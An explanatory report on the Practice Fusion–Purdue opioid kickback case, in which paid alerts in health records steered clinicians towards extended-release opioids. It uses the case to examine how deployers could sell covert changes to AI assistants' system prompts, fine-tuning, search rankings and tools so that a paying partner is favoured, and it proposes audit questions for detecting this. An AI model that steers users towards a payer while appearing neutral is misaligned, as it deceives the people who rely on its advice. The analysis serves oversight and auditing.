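# The Practice Fusion Opioid Case and Paid Changes to AI Assistants' Defaults

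## Defaults in health records and in AI assistants

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco software company, supplied electronic health records to tens of thousands of clinicians in the United States, generally for free. From July 2016 to the spring of 2019, its software showed them alerts about their patients' pain. An opioid maker had paid almost $1 million for this feature, and its marketers had helped design it. Both companies expected it to increase prescriptions of extended-release opioids, which release their dose over many hours and carry greater risks of overdose and death than immediate-release forms. In January 2020, Practice Fusion admitted that the payment was a kickback and agreed to pay $145 million to resolve criminal and civil cases. The U.S. Department of Justice set out the facts that month in two court papers, the *Information* (2020), which is the formal charge, and the *Statement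 of Facts* (2020), which the company accepted as true.

A similar arrangement is possible with AI assistants, programs such as ChatGPT that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. The company that offers an assistant can change its behaviour for every user at once, and another company may be willing to pay for the change. To judge such a change, a reader first needs a few terms from medical software, because "default" has several meanings there that accounts of the opioid case tend not to distinguish.

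### Records, decision support and order sets

An electronic health record (EHR) is software in which clinicians keep patient records and order drugs, tests and procedures. Practice Fusion's EHR ran in the cloud. In *The Impact of Manipulated CDS Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision*, an economic study of the case, Li and Zhou (2025) note the company's claim that the software updated itself without clinicians having to do anything. They also found that doctors rarely change systems. Among the doctors they studied in the federal incentive programme, the chance of switching in a given year was 0.08% for a switch to Practice Fusion and 0.3% for a switch to any other system. A vendor's changes therefore reach clinicians automatically, and those clinicians are very unlikely to move to another system.

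Clinical decision support (CDS) is the part of an EHR that prompts or advises a clinician about the patient on the screen. *Clinical Decision Support*, from the federal office for health information technology (ONC), lists a broad range of such tools: alerts and reminders, guidelines, documentation templates, data summaries, diagnostic support and order sets. An earlier tipsheet, ONC's *Clinical Decision Support* (2014), gives a subtle example, a display that informs the doctor without interrupting by showing abnormal blood pressure readings in red and normal ones in black. The tipsheet describes this as better than a pop-up for some purposes, since clinicians who receive too many alerts begin to ignore them. CDS is called sponsored when an outside company, usually a drug maker, pays to develop it.

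An order set is a prepackaged group of orders for a particular diagnosis or occasion. For instance, a doctor admitting a patient to hospital can sign one form that already lists the usual blood tests and drugs, instead of writing each order separately. Order sets and alerts are both decision support, but a government glossary entry, the eCQI Resource Center's *Clinical decision support (CDS) alerts*, classifies order sets as passive and alerts as active.

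### Three kinds of default

A default is what a system does or shows unless someone changes it. The most familiar kind is a pre-selected option, such as a ticked box or a quantity already filled in. According to UCSF's *Opioid Prescriptions Affected by Computer Settings*, the emergency department at UCSF Medical Center once had a preset of 20 pills for common opioid prescriptions, while the one at Highland Hospital in Oakland had a preset of 12. Doctors at either hospital could type another number. People do not always notice when a preset changes. For *Surgeons’ Perspectives on Changing the Default Number of Doses for Opioid Prescriptions*, researchers interviewed 16 ear, nose and throat surgeons after their EHR's preset had dropped from 30 doses to 12. None knew about the change. Ten had since written at least one prescription for exactly 12 doses, and some of those ten were sure that they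 had not.

An alert that appears without being requested is another kind of default. It interrupts the clinician with one subject at a moment somebody else chose, but it fills in nothing, and the clinician still has to act for anything to follow. *Stakeholder bias in best practice advisories*, an article on the ethics of these pop-ups, warns that hospitals, drug companies or doctors can bias them without the recipient's knowledge.

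The third kind is the make-up of a menu, meaning which options appear, in what order, and which share a line. *Use of defaults on an electronic prescribing tool* (Herbert, Bordeaux and colleagues, 2013) describes a small change of this sort at a hospital in Bristol, where one intravenous fluid, starch, was removed from a prescribing template. Doctors could still order it elsewhere in the same system, yet the mean volume per patient fell from 480 ml to 21 ml. This was a before-and-after comparison without a control group, and the doctors already meant to use less starch, so the menu change can't explain the whole fall, though it probably explains much of it.

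The clearest evidence that the kind of default matters comes from a trial that replaced one kind with another. In *Effect of a Default Order vs an Alert*, Mehta, Torgersen and colleagues (2022) studied hepatitis C screening of 7,634 patients at two hospitals in Pennsylvania, where state law required hospitals to offer the test. A pop-up initially told clinicians to order the test or give a reason for not doing so. The hospitals then replaced the pop-up, one after the other, with a pre-ticked order for the test in the admission order set. Clinicians ordered the test for 42.4% of patients with the alert and 80.5% with the pre-ticked order. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that the tick was not the only difference, since the new order was also in a form that doctors were already completing and saved them clicks. Few doctors also have a reason to resist a routine blood test. Still, an insistent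 alert and a pre-selected order are not interchangeable, so a figure for one should not be used for the other.

### What the opioid alerts were not

The court papers in the Practice Fusion case describe three linked alerts and a drop-down menu of treatments, together known as the Pain CDS. People often say the company altered the defaults in its order sets, but the papers mention neither an order set nor a preselected option. Ignoring the alerts did not order an opioid. The menu in the U.S. Department of Justice's charge has ten entries in alphabetical order, "each on equal footing". Opioid therapy comes seventh, below physical therapy and non-opioid painkillers.

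The Pain CDS was an alert that appeared unprompted, followed by a menu. It resembles what researchers call active choice. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, a systematic review, uses that term for a prompt to choose with no option pre-selected, and groups it separately from pre-selected defaults and order sets.

The menu was flawed because it gave every option equal standing. The federal guideline of March 2016 preferred treatments other than opioids for chronic pain, and told clinicians who did start an opioid to begin with an immediate-release form. The menu listed opioids as equal to the other treatments and put short-acting and extended-release opioids together on one line. Prosecutors called the equal footing "contrary to accepted medical practice". Although an alphabetical list looks fair, it distorts the choice when the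 evidence favors some options over others.

The mix-up over order sets may come from related research. STAT's *Without Oversight, Electronic Prescribing Can Harm Patients* (2020), a commentary on the settlement, correctly referred to drop-down menus, then discussed a hospital study of preset opioid quantities. *Experiences and Outcomes of Using e-Prescribing for Opioids*, a review of 32 articles, calls such presets "default order sets". Eight of the articles covered them, and six of those eight reported lower doses afterwards. The opioid defaults studied most in this literature were mostly attempts to reduce prescribing.

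An auditor who checked Practice Fusion's software only for boxes ticked in the drug maker's favour would have found none and might have approved it.

### Who stands where around an assistant

Four parties matter when money changes an assistant's behaviour. The developer trains the AI model. The deployer offers an assistant to users and sets how it behaves across the whole service. One company can be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT, but a bank or a travel site may well rent a model from a developer and put its own name on the product. The user types the question. The commercial partner is a separate company that gains when users choose its product.

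Clinics already run assistants of this kind. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports on AI Consult, a tool that the clinic group Penda gave its own clinicians. Penda was the deployer, its clinicians were the users, and the report describes no commercial partner. In the opioid case, Practice Fusion built and ran the software, doctors were the users, and the drug company was the commercial partner. The patients who took the drugs did not use the software.

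The deployer needs the most scrutiny because it controls the service and can sell changes to it. A developer that is not also the deployer may never learn of such a sale.

### Where a deployer can change the behaviour

The quickest place to change an AI assistant's defaults is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the deployer gives the model and the user normally does not see. Suppose a travel assistant has been naming hotels by price and location, and the deployer adds one sentence telling it to name a certain chain first whenever that chain has a room. Every user then gets the equivalent of a reordered menu in a health record. If the sentence instead told the model to bring up the chain whenever anyone mentioned a trip, the result would be closer to an alert.

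A deployer can also train a finished model on additional examples, which adjusts the model's numerical weights. For example, the deployer of a personal finance assistant might train it on several thousand sample conversations in which the adviser, asked about savings, suggests one particular bank. The assistant would then tend to suggest that bank without being instructed to, so reading its system prompt would not reveal the bias.

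Many assistants also search for information before they answer. The search step selects documents or listings, and the model writes its reply from them. The deployer decides which sources the search covers and how to rank the results. If a plumbing firm pays to move from ninth place to first, and the model reads only the first three listings, the firm will start to appear in answers without any change to the model. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) checked the local doctors, care facilities and firms that AI systems recommended against government registries, and found that the set-ups without search fabricated referrals. The finding holds only for the systems, trades and period of the audit, but it suggests that the search step can determine whether a recommended business exists, as well as which one comes first.

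Tools are functions that the model can call to do something outside the conversation, such as checking a price or making a booking. An assistant that helps people refill prescriptions might have a price-checking tool for only one pharmacy chain. Even if it reports that chain's prices accurately, it will send nearly everyone there because it has no other prices to compare.

The last layer is the screen around the answer. A grocery assistant could describe three pasta sauces evenly, then show a button below the text that is already set to add the partner's sauce to the basket. That is a pre-selected option in the strict sense, and a reviewer who read only the model's words would miss it. Penda's tool, AI Consult, shows how much a deployer can do at this layer, for good reasons, to give the model's advice more weight without changing its wording. The tool marked its responses green, yellow or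 red by severity. Penda's managers worried that clinicians were often not heeding the red responses, so they counted how often each clinician left a case in red and shared the figures, along with how each clinician compared with colleagues.

Deployers routinely rewrite prompts, retrain models and rearrange screens, mostly to improve the product, and none of these changes is suspect in itself. Some deployers also take money openly by running labelled advertisements beside a chatbot's answers. The worry is that someone could pay to influence the advice itself. Clinicians have begun to raise this concern. In the survey behind *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), which concerns AI systems that prescribe drugs on their own, one anonymous respondent wondered "whether pharma or AI companies are able to influence the AI recommendations" for commercial ends. Doctors using Practice Fusion faced that sort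 of influence for almost three years, even though the software had no language model and did not tick any boxes for them. When does a change to an AI assistant that a third party paid for repeat what happened to those doctors?

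## What Practice Fusion built for the opioid maker

The opioid maker was Purdue Pharma, the Connecticut company that sold OxyContin. Prosecutors at first called it only "Pharma Co. X", but its name became public in other ways. Practice Fusion and the government agree on the events in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*. The formal charge adds many details about discussions inside Purdue. Practice Fusion did not admit those details, and they were not tested at trial because prosecutors agreed to put the case on hold.

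### Free software and paid alerts

Practice Fusion started in 2005, and by September 2013 its investors valued it at around $700 million, according to Li and Zhou. Since most doctors paid nothing for its EHR, the company sold advertising on the platform and charged drug makers for sponsored CDS. Brouwer (2020), who covered the case for the Vermont newspaper *Seven Days*, describes a deal with Merck to alert doctors when a patient was due for a vaccine.

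The vaccine alert helps explain how sponsorship could seem harmless. Merck earns money when a doctor gives one of its vaccines, but if the patient is due for the vaccine, the alert prompts ordinary good care. Federal regulations also provided for decision support in EHRs, so such alerts were a recognised part of the software. But nothing in the arrangement guaranteed that the next sponsor's interests would match the patient's.

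The government claimed in its civil case that Practice Fusion made 14 sponsorship deals of this kind between 2013 and 2017, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors*. Practice Fusion admitted only the opioid deal. For the others, the US Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay Largest Criminal Fine in Vermont History* alleges that sponsors could choose the guidelines behind an alert, set the criteria for showing it and in some cases draft its wording.

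### From screening for abuse to finding new patients

Practice Fusion and Purdue began talking in the fall of 2013. One early idea was to use the EHR to check whether patients were suitable for long-term opioid therapy, including whether they had a history of substance abuse. Such a tool would have steered some doctors away from prescribing. Instead, the companies developed an alert to increase sales of Purdue's extended-release opioids.

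In April 2014, as the talks turned towards Purdue's commercial aims, someone at Practice Fusion emailed a warning to the sales representative on the account. The sender wrote that indicating Purdue had influenced clinical decisions through sponsorship money "has legal implications", unlike a marketing programme that influenced prescribing by displaying a banner.

The contrast makes sense because a doctor who sees a banner advertisement knows that a company bought it and can discount it, whereas an alert inside the patient's record looks like advice from the software. The email is less clear evidence of a guilty conscience, since "indicating" may mean that the writer was worried about admitting the influence rather than about the influence itself. Either way, someone at Practice Fusion had noticed the legal problem almost two years before the companies signed a contract.

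Practice Fusion continued its sales effort in May 2014 by sending Purdue news stories about its vaccine alert. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's charge, an employee forwarded the news to Purdue's chief executive, who replied that the key was "understanding how it grows or protects scripts", meaning prescriptions.

By March 2015 Purdue had a problem for the alert to solve. The sales representative told colleagues that the average dose of Purdue's leading product was falling because doctors were hesitant about high doses, mostly due to "political pressure". Purdue was therefore considering pain assessment tools for every visit and before every prescription. A doctor who records a pain score of six out of ten has a problem on the chart that calls for some response. According to the charge, Purdue expected repeated assessment to increase prescriptions of extended-release opioids.

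On March 31, Practice Fusion's staff gave a slide presentation at Purdue's headquarters, proposing an alert "based on" the brand objectives of Purdue's three extended-release products, with a target group for each. One group was "opioid naive" patients, who had not previously been prescribed opioids. The other two were patients taking immediate-release oxycodone and patients taking immediate-release hydrocodone. These immediate-release drugs were less profitable for Purdue than its extended-release ones. Purdue confirmed that it wanted to target all three groups.

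### The sales model

Practice Fusion's director of national accounts then estimated what the alert would be worth to Purdue. An April 1 internal email listed three sources of value: keeping patients on a consistent dose for the two years of the proposed programme, converting patients from immediate to extended release, and increasing use within a market that Purdue already dominated. The April 24 version of the estimate forecast that Purdue would gain 2,777 patients and $8.46 million to $11.28 million in revenue, or roughly $3,000 to $4,000 per new patient. Practice Fusion put the return at 5.8 to 7.8 times Purdue's cost.

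These were a salesman's forecasts, and Purdue's marketers made different ones. They expected 22,500 patients to switch to extended-release opioids, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's charge, but put the return at only 2 to 1, and later at 1.31 to 1. Purdue therefore expected about eight times as many patients as Practice Fusion did, but a much smaller profit. Neither forecast is good evidence of how the alert would affect prescribing, but together they show that both companies judged the price by the prescriptions they expected.

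Practice Fusion understood that it was unlawful to sell decision support on the sponsor's expected return. On April 22, its director of national accounts wrote that the plan had to include a return on investment (ROI) because the audience worked in marketing. The next day he instructed, "Don't include the ROI in the proposal." The team would instead take the client through it in person. A draft presentation still contained the 5.8-to-1 figure on April 24, but the slides for the April 30 meeting omitted it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's later charge against Purdue. A senior vice president at Practice Fusion was pleased that the final slides would let the team "voice over" the commercial impact.

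In May, one employee joked about the omission by asking the director for the "final pricing model", then adding "without saying ROI" and asking for the ROI spreadsheet, with a winking face. An outside reviewer who received only the final proposal could not have found the calculation that justified the price.

The companies could also describe the deal as a research study. On April 29, the senior vice president wrote that "the goal here is to sell it as a study" while getting commercial money moved over or added to make the deal work, and noted an urgent need for revenue. The two sides met again at Purdue's headquarters on September 1, with marketing staff for all three opioid brands attending, and Practice Fusion asked for about $1 million. The proposal still included a study, which Practice Fusion had kept partly to make the deal look like a legitimate medical project. An employee reported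 the day after the meeting that Purdue's product managers did not care about the study and that "this was all about marketing".

The person who had written the warning about banners passed the September slides to a colleague, noting that marketing people had been in the room "instead of outcomes" staff. The person also wrote that several things in the proposal were incorrect and added, "Please do not share." Within two days, Practice Fusion sent Purdue a revised presentation whose goals included a detailed analysis of conversion to extended-release opioids.

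### Why an alert without a brand name paid

The proposed messages were "unbranded", meaning doctors would see the words "extended release" but not "OxyContin". Purdue's three brands were to split the cost equally, and the stated reason was that this was "a non branded effort". It isn't obvious why a company would spend $1 million of marketing money on messages that never name its products.

Purdue stood to gain the most from the alert because of its market share. It had told Practice Fusion that it held 83% of the market for branded extended-release opioids. If the alert produced 100 extra prescriptions for these drugs, and doctors divided them among the brands as they already did, Purdue would get 83. A competitor with a tenth of the market would get about ten, so most of the extra sales it paid for would go to Purdue.

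The 83% excludes generic extended-release opioids. Some extra prescriptions would have gone to generic manufacturers, so Purdue's share of the whole increase would have been smaller than in this example. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's charge, Purdue's planners calculated the 2-to-1 return from the company's share of the branded market. Their internal plan classed the project under "Grow the ERO market", where ERO stands for extended-release opioid.

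Listing a class of drugs instead of recommending OxyContin by name probably also made the pop-up more persuasive, because it looked like medical information rather than an advertisement. According to the charge, Purdue's marketers liked that the alert would, in effect, let the company be present in the exam room.

A check for brand names would therefore miss this alert's commercial purpose. For a company that has most of a market, promoting the whole category is nearly the same as promoting its own product, so a reviewer needs to know the sponsor's market share as well as the alert's wording.

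### The contract and the marketers' edits

The contract took effect on March 1, 2016. Purdue agreed to pay $144,600 for a "Retrospective Analysis" and $815,100 for work on the alerts, a total of $959,700. In the US Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement with Purdue Pharma L.P* (2020), Purdue confirmed that the money came from the marketing funds of its three extended-release brands. The alerts were to run from July 2016 to June 2017.

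In the contract, the companies promised to follow national evidence-based guidelines and said that the project "will not encourage the prescribing or utilization" of Purdue-specific products. The second promise might have been true in a narrow sense, since the alerts never named a Purdue drug, but it is harder to reconcile with the companies' working notes. A Practice Fusion summary of the first design call defined success as increased prescriptions for "EROs in general and specifically" Purdue's own, with the word "APPROPRIATELY" in capitals.

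The contract also provided for "awareness messages" about the alerts. Practice Fusion would send these to the clinicians whose patients Purdue hoped to convert, namely those who prescribed immediate-release opioids or non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs) such as ibuprofen.

Purdue's marketers started editing before the contract took effect. On January 29, its director of e-marketing asked for a box that doctors could tick to record that they had started a patient on an extended-release opioid. He wrote that this would "trigger the prescriber to assess again" whether the treatment needed to change. On February 3, Practice Fusion's director of national accounts sent back a draft that listed extended-release opioids as a treatment option. Neither man was a physician. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer approved the change but had no experience treating pain or prescribing these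 drugs.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's charge, the edit was meant to win approval for the project from Purdue's head of marketing. He wanted to see a mock-up first, and the e-marketing director suggested to Practice Fusion that a version "with ERO message added" would satisfy him. Marketing staff also made other decisions that would normally belong to clinicians, according to the same charge. They chose the pain questionnaire and helped define chronic pain, and the e-marketing director had to approve the logic for when an alert appeared.

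In April 2016 Purdue asked for the treatment menu to list the treatments discussed in a *New England Journal of Medicine* article about opioid abuse, with opioids added. The article warned that it was not meant as clinical instruction in treating chronic pain. It also named extended-release formulations among the risk factors for overdose or addiction, and it recommended precautions such as screening questionnaires, prescription-monitoring databases and urine tests. The companies used the list of treatments but left out every precaution, including screening for abuse, which they had already dropped once early in the talks.

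In a document dated April 5, a Purdue physician asked whether the project was a study or marketing, and noted that the pain questionnaire could increase use of extended-release opioids. Another concern listed there was about appearances: "Can't look as if we are directing information or therapy".

In June, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's charge against Purdue, the physician told a superior that colleagues had agreed to take the project in a better direction. The change affected only the analysis, not the alerts. Purdue would now measure prescriptions by chemical compound instead of focusing on switches to extended release or increased sales of its own products. If that account is right, an internal objection made the project harder to evaluate without making it safer. The shorter list of agreed facts behind Purdue's guilty plea omits this episode, so the episode has weaker support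 than the contract or the pitch.

### Three alerts and a menu

The Pain CDS went live around July 6, 2016. Its three alerts worked in sequence. To illustrate, an imaginary patient sees a doctor about a twisted knee in September and a stiff neck in November.

At each visit, the first alert encourages the doctor to record a pain score from zero to ten. A patient might rate knee pain at five and neck pain at four. Two scores of four or more within three months trigger the second alert, as does a diagnosis of chronic pain. This alert suggests the Brief Pain Inventory, a questionnaire about the pain's severity and its effect on the patient's life. The patient describes the pain now and on average, and at its worst and least over the past 24 hours.

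The third alert calls for a follow-up plan. It appears when a patient reports pain at four or above twice within four months, or when an inventory is completed for someone with chronic pain. The doctor can fill in the plan from a drop-down menu that includes "Opioid Therapy (short-acting, long-acting/extended release)". The imaginary patient has had two minor complaints and no lasting pain, yet the software has suggested a drug intended for severe, continuous pain.

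The first alert generated the pain scores that triggered the second and third, and the second prompted the inventory that could also trigger the third. Asking patients about pain and writing a plan for those who have it are both normal, so a reviewer who examined the alerts one at a time could have approved each of them. The harm came from combining the low thresholds with the final menu.

The contract attached federal quality measure 131, which required a follow-up plan whenever a pain assessment was positive. The Pain CDS prompted for fewer plans than that, only when the pain was chronic or had passed the threshold more than once. This narrower rule probably still served sales, because patients with recurring pain were the best prospects for a long-acting drug. It also let the companies cite an official measure while deciding for themselves which patients needed a plan.

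### The guideline and the label

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published its guideline on opioids for chronic pain on about March 15, 2016, two weeks after the contract took effect and 16 weeks before the alerts went live. People working on the design at both companies had read it, including Practice Fusion's chief medical officer. The design departed from both the guideline and the label that the Food and Drug Administration had already approved for Purdue's leading drug.

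| What the Pain CDS did | CDC guideline, March 2016 | Label of Purdue's leading drug, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Listed extended-release opioids for patients with scores as low as 4 out of 10 | Reserve them for severe, continuous pain | For pain severe enough to need daily, round-the-clock, long-term opioid treatment |
| Listed them for patients who had never taken opioids | Start with immediate release; consider extended release only after at least a week of daily use | Reserve for patients for whom alternatives, including immediate-release opioids, are ineffective, not tolerated or inadequate |
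| Gave them equal standing with non-opioid treatments | Prefer non-drug and non-opioid treatments for chronic pain | Use only where alternatives are inadequate |
| Suggested them after separate complaints of acute pain | Reserve them for severe, continuous pain | For pain that needs long-term treatment |
| Listed them whatever the clinician's expertise | No recommendation on this point among those the prosecutors cited | Only clinicians knowledgeable about potent opioids for chronic pain should prescribe |

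The CDC had also found insufficient evidence that long-term opioid therapy helped people with chronic pain, and evidence that serious harms increased with the dose. Extended-release opioids were still legal, though, and the label allowed them for some patients. A menu that offered them only to those patients could have been consistent with both the CDC guideline and the label.

Practice Fusion very probably had the data to build such a menu. To find customers for Purdue, it had offered in its sales pitch to direct messages to the doctors of patients who were taking immediate-release oxycodone or hydrocodone, or no opioids. The guideline's advice depended on the same distinction, but the finished menu did not use patients' opioid history to protect them.

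The omission is more serious because the companies had promised each other in their contract to follow national guidelines, so they could not later say that the CDC's advice was irrelevant to the project. They circulated the new guideline in both offices but incorporated none of its recommendations.

### From July 2016 to the spring of 2019

By November 30, 2016, the alerts had appeared during 21 million visits, or about 140,000 a day. They had reached 97,000 healthcare providers treating 7.5 million patients.

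According to the U.S. Department of Justice's charge, Purdue's marketers asked in October when they would see an analysis of the commercial impact, and the director of e-marketing replied that he was not sure Purdue could do one "in this environment". Purdue still told Practice Fusion to find out whether the alerts were changing prescribing.

The companies met at Purdue's headquarters on December 14. Practice Fusion's staff reported "a general shift toward EROs from IROs" (immediate-release opioids) since the alerts had started. The shift was largest in emergency medicine, orthopaedics and pain medicine. The shift in emergency medicine should have worried everyone present, because emergency doctors mostly see sudden pain, and the label reserved the drug for pain that needed long-term treatment.

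The same presentation included Practice Fusion's comparison of pain scores for patients on several types of treatment, in which extended-release opioids came last. Of the 2,055 patients who received them, 805 (39.17%) had less pain afterwards and 639 had more. This was a simple comparison of records, and doctors may well have given these drugs to people whose pain was harder to treat, so the figures do not prove that the drugs worked less well than the others. But they gave neither company any reason to believe that the shift was helping patients.

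A Purdue lawyer who attended the meeting had reservations about the Pain CDS, noted that it had not gone through appropriate legal review at Purdue, and considered "pausing" it. The alerts had been running for five months by then. Purdue did not pause them, but over the next few weeks it asked Practice Fusion for documents so that it could conduct the review.

Practice Fusion's director of national accounts collected the documents. He had built the sales model and ordered his colleagues to keep it out of the written proposal, and he was the only employee who received a commission on the deal. His documents did not explain the programme's commercial objective, so a review that relied on them would have missed the main fact about the programme. Purdue's lawyers could have looked for the objective in their own company's marketing plans. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's charge against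 Purdue, a researcher at the company was still suggesting more than six months later that a compliance officer ask the marketing department for the proposal and for anything about "the objective of increasing opioid sales".

Meanwhile, the companies presented their work in public. The U.S. Department of Justice describes a symposium poster in which they concluded that decision support could help doctors follow guidelines for chronic pain. The poster reported that the share of care plans with opioid therapy had fallen from 33.1% to 20.2%. But the alerts also caused doctors to write thousands more care plans each month, so the number of plans with opioids could still have risen. If a clinic went from 1,000 plans to 2,000, those percentages would mean a rise from 331 plans with opioids to 404. The poster covered what doctors had written in care plans and did not assess prescriptions for extended-release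 opioids, which Purdue had paid to increase.

Purdue made its last payment in December 2016, and the agreed year ended in June 2017. The alerts stayed in the software for almost two more years. By the spring of 2019 they had gone off about 230 million times, and clinicians who received them had prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. Prosecutors sometimes give 230 million as the number of patient visits, but the version Practice Fusion accepted counts alerts. The alert count is safer to use because a single visit could set off more than one alert.

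Practice Fusion removed the Pain CDS and all its other alerts that drug companies had paid for in the spring of 2019. No internal review prompted the programme's end. Prosecutors warned the company that same spring that they were ready to charge it. Practice Fusion had told the government several times that it had found nothing troubling, according to the US Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020), and it did not disclose the scheme even after prosecutors formally requested documents about Purdue.

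### How "Pharma Co. X" turned out to be Purdue

Prosecutors announced the case on January 27, 2020 without naming the opioid maker. Christina Nolan, the U.S. Attorney for Vermont, said this was because the opioid maker had not been indicted, Brouwer reported. Practice Fusion had to publish the documents behind the case on a website, but its agreement with prosecutors required it to black out anything that would identify the opioid maker, its employees or its brands until prosecutors said otherwise. More than 400 documents eventually went online.

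The identity of Pharma Co. X emerged almost at once. Brouwer compared documents that prosecutors had cited with others that named Purdue as Practice Fusion's partner in the programme, and concluded that the company was Purdue. Spector and Hals reported the same for Reuters, citing people familiar with the matter. A few days later, Mann (2020), in *Health Care Software Firm Fined $145M In Opioid Scheme With Drug Companies*, also made the connection from public documents. Purdue said it was cooperating with federal investigators and declined to comment further.

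These reports were persuasive because they used different kinds of evidence, but they still relied on journalists' inferences and anonymous sources. Purdue confirmed them in October 2020, when it signed a plea agreement that named Practice Fusion and set out the payments. The US Department of Justice identified the drugs as OxyContin, Butrans and Hysingla. According to the department, Purdue's chairman admitted at a hearing that November that the company had conspired with Practice Fusion to break the federal law against kickbacks.

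One clue had been public since 2017, when researchers from Purdue and Practice Fusion announced a study of pain alerts covering roughly 13 million patients. The Los Angeles Times noticed that the tool in the study had features identical to those described in the court papers. Readers of the announcement could have learned that the two companies were working together on alerts, but not that Purdue's marketing department had paid for them to sell more opioids. A dermatologist near Atlanta who had used Practice Fusion's software for five years found out from the news in January 2020, and she did not remember seeing the alert.

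## Telling a paid change from ordinary configuration

A shop that runs an assistant normally tells it to sell the shop's own goods. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how OpenAI wants its models to behave, gives the example of a fictional store, Acme, which instructs the model not to bring up other stores and to steer questions about them back to Acme's products. When a customer asks for a competitor's product, the approved reply is to decline politely and offer to describe similar Acme products. This misleads nobody, because people expect a shop's assistant to promote the shop's own goods.

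Suppose instead that a maker of food mixers pays Acme to have the assistant recommend its mixer whenever a customer asks which one is best. The customer still expects Acme's goods, but may reasonably think that the shop is comparing the mixers on its shelves. The instruction might be one line in the system prompt, between a line about tone and a line about opening hours. An auditor needs some way to pick that line out from the others, and the opioid case suggests six questions to ask:

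1. Did a third party pay for the change?
2. Was the purpose to move users' choices towards the payer?
3. Did the payer shape the content?
4. Did the deployer present the result as neutral?
5. Did the result depart from an independent standard?
6. Did the companies count success in sales?

### Payment and purpose

Few payments will be as easy to find as Purdue's, which was set out in a written contract. A partner might instead pay a commission on each sale, supply data at a discount, or promise future business. An auditor should therefore ask what the deployer receives, in any form, from companies that benefit from the change.

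A commercial slant in an assistant's answers does not show that anyone paid the deployer. A manufacturer can pay a review site, and the assistant can then draw on the review without the deployer receiving anything. Rijo (2026), in *86% of AI best-product answers cite a commercial source, GetCited finds*, describes an analysis in which 25.4% of the web pages cited in AI shopping answers disclosed affiliate or other paid ties, though the analyst sells article placements, so the figure calls for caution. A slant may also arise without any payment. Wanjek (2026), in *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots*, reports a study in which five AI models overwhelmingly favoured familiar drug brands over alternatives with the same active ingredient. The researchers linked the preference to name recognition and online visibility.

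An assistant can also mislead customers without any outside payment, when its slant serves the deployer's own corporate group. For example, a bank's assistant might recommend the bank's insurance subsidiary while appearing to compare the whole market. The customer is then as badly informed as if an outside insurer had paid for the recommendation. This is worth investigating, but the opioid case is a weaker guide to it because no outsider bought the change.

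A partner may also pay for something other than influence. An airline might pay to connect its live timetable to a travel assistant so that the assistant stops quoting cancelled flights. A useful check is whether the partner would pay the same if its share of bookings never rose. Purdue judged the price by the prescriptions it expected, so it would not have paid the same without them.

### Content and appearance

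Payment becomes a concern when the payer can change the advice itself, rather than just write its own advertisements. The payer might change the wording, the order of the options, the list they come from or the conditions that trigger a suggestion. Purdue's marketers influenced most of these. The trigger conditions are easy to overlook because they contain no promotional language, but in the Pain CDS, the low threshold for an alert probably mattered as much as anything on the menu.

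Whether the result looks neutral depends on what the user sees. The Practice Fusion employee drew this distinction when contrasting sponsored decision support with a banner. A deployer can create an impression of impartiality without claiming to be impartial. If someone asks an assistant for a good plumber and gets one name with two reasons, the form of the reply suggests that the assistant chose the plumber on merit.

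### Standards and sales

For the opioid alerts, the independent standard was the CDC guideline and the drug's label. Most consumer questions have no standard that authoritative, but the user's request can often serve as one. If someone asks for the cheapest direct flight with one checked bag, an answer that puts a more expensive flight first fails that standard. A request for "nice running shoes" gives an auditor much less to check the answer against.

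A paid change can also stay within the standard. If a guideline recommends two drugs equally, a sponsor could move thousands of patients from one to the other without any answer contradicting the guideline. Merck's vaccine alert is a milder example. Meeting the standard therefore suggests less harm to the user, but it does not show that the arrangement is acceptable.

Counting the sales that result from supposed advice can be a sign of a paid change, though counting sales proves little by itself because every advertiser does it. A team improving an assistant would normally track errors, complaints or completed tasks. If its reports show a partner's extra bookings instead, the partner's interest is probably guiding the work. Practice Fusion kept its return-on-investment figures out of the written proposal, so an auditor should ask the sales staff for their spreadsheets as well as read the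 contract.

The questions test for different things, so it would be a mistake to count the yes answers. A change resembles the Pain CDS if someone paid for it and influenced the advice, and the advice appears neutral. Purpose and sales targets are mainly evidence of what the companies intended, while the gap between the advice and the standard gives an idea of how much harm to expect.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

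OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026. By the end of August, they were available in more than 40 countries and bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Adults on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan see the ads, usually below an answer.

OpenAI explains its terms for ads in a help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*. It labels the ads and runs them on separate systems from the chat model, and it says that advertisers cannot "shape, rank, or alter" the model's responses. The ad system picks ads that suit the conversation, then ranks them by factors that include relevance and the advertisers' bids. By default the model has no access to the ad below its answer, but a user can choose to share the ad and ask about it.

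If this account is accurate, advertisers buy a place beside the answer but no influence over it. Some outside evidence fits this account. *Ads Inside AI Assistants* (2026), an article by the marketing company KampaignLab, reports that 88% of advertisers were not cited in the answer beside their ad. This figure can't settle the matter because it doesn't show how often the same companies would have appeared in the answer if they had not advertised.

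Health and finance ads are a harder test, and OpenAI allowed them gradually. Its launch announcement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), said that ads could not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". According to the changelog in OpenAI's *Ad policies*, in April the company stopped blocking ads by default from conversations about medical, legal and financial advice. In July it specified which health and finance products qualified, and in August it permitted ads for legal services in the United States. Marketing Brew's *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals* reports that OpenAI also began admitting more financial brands in May.

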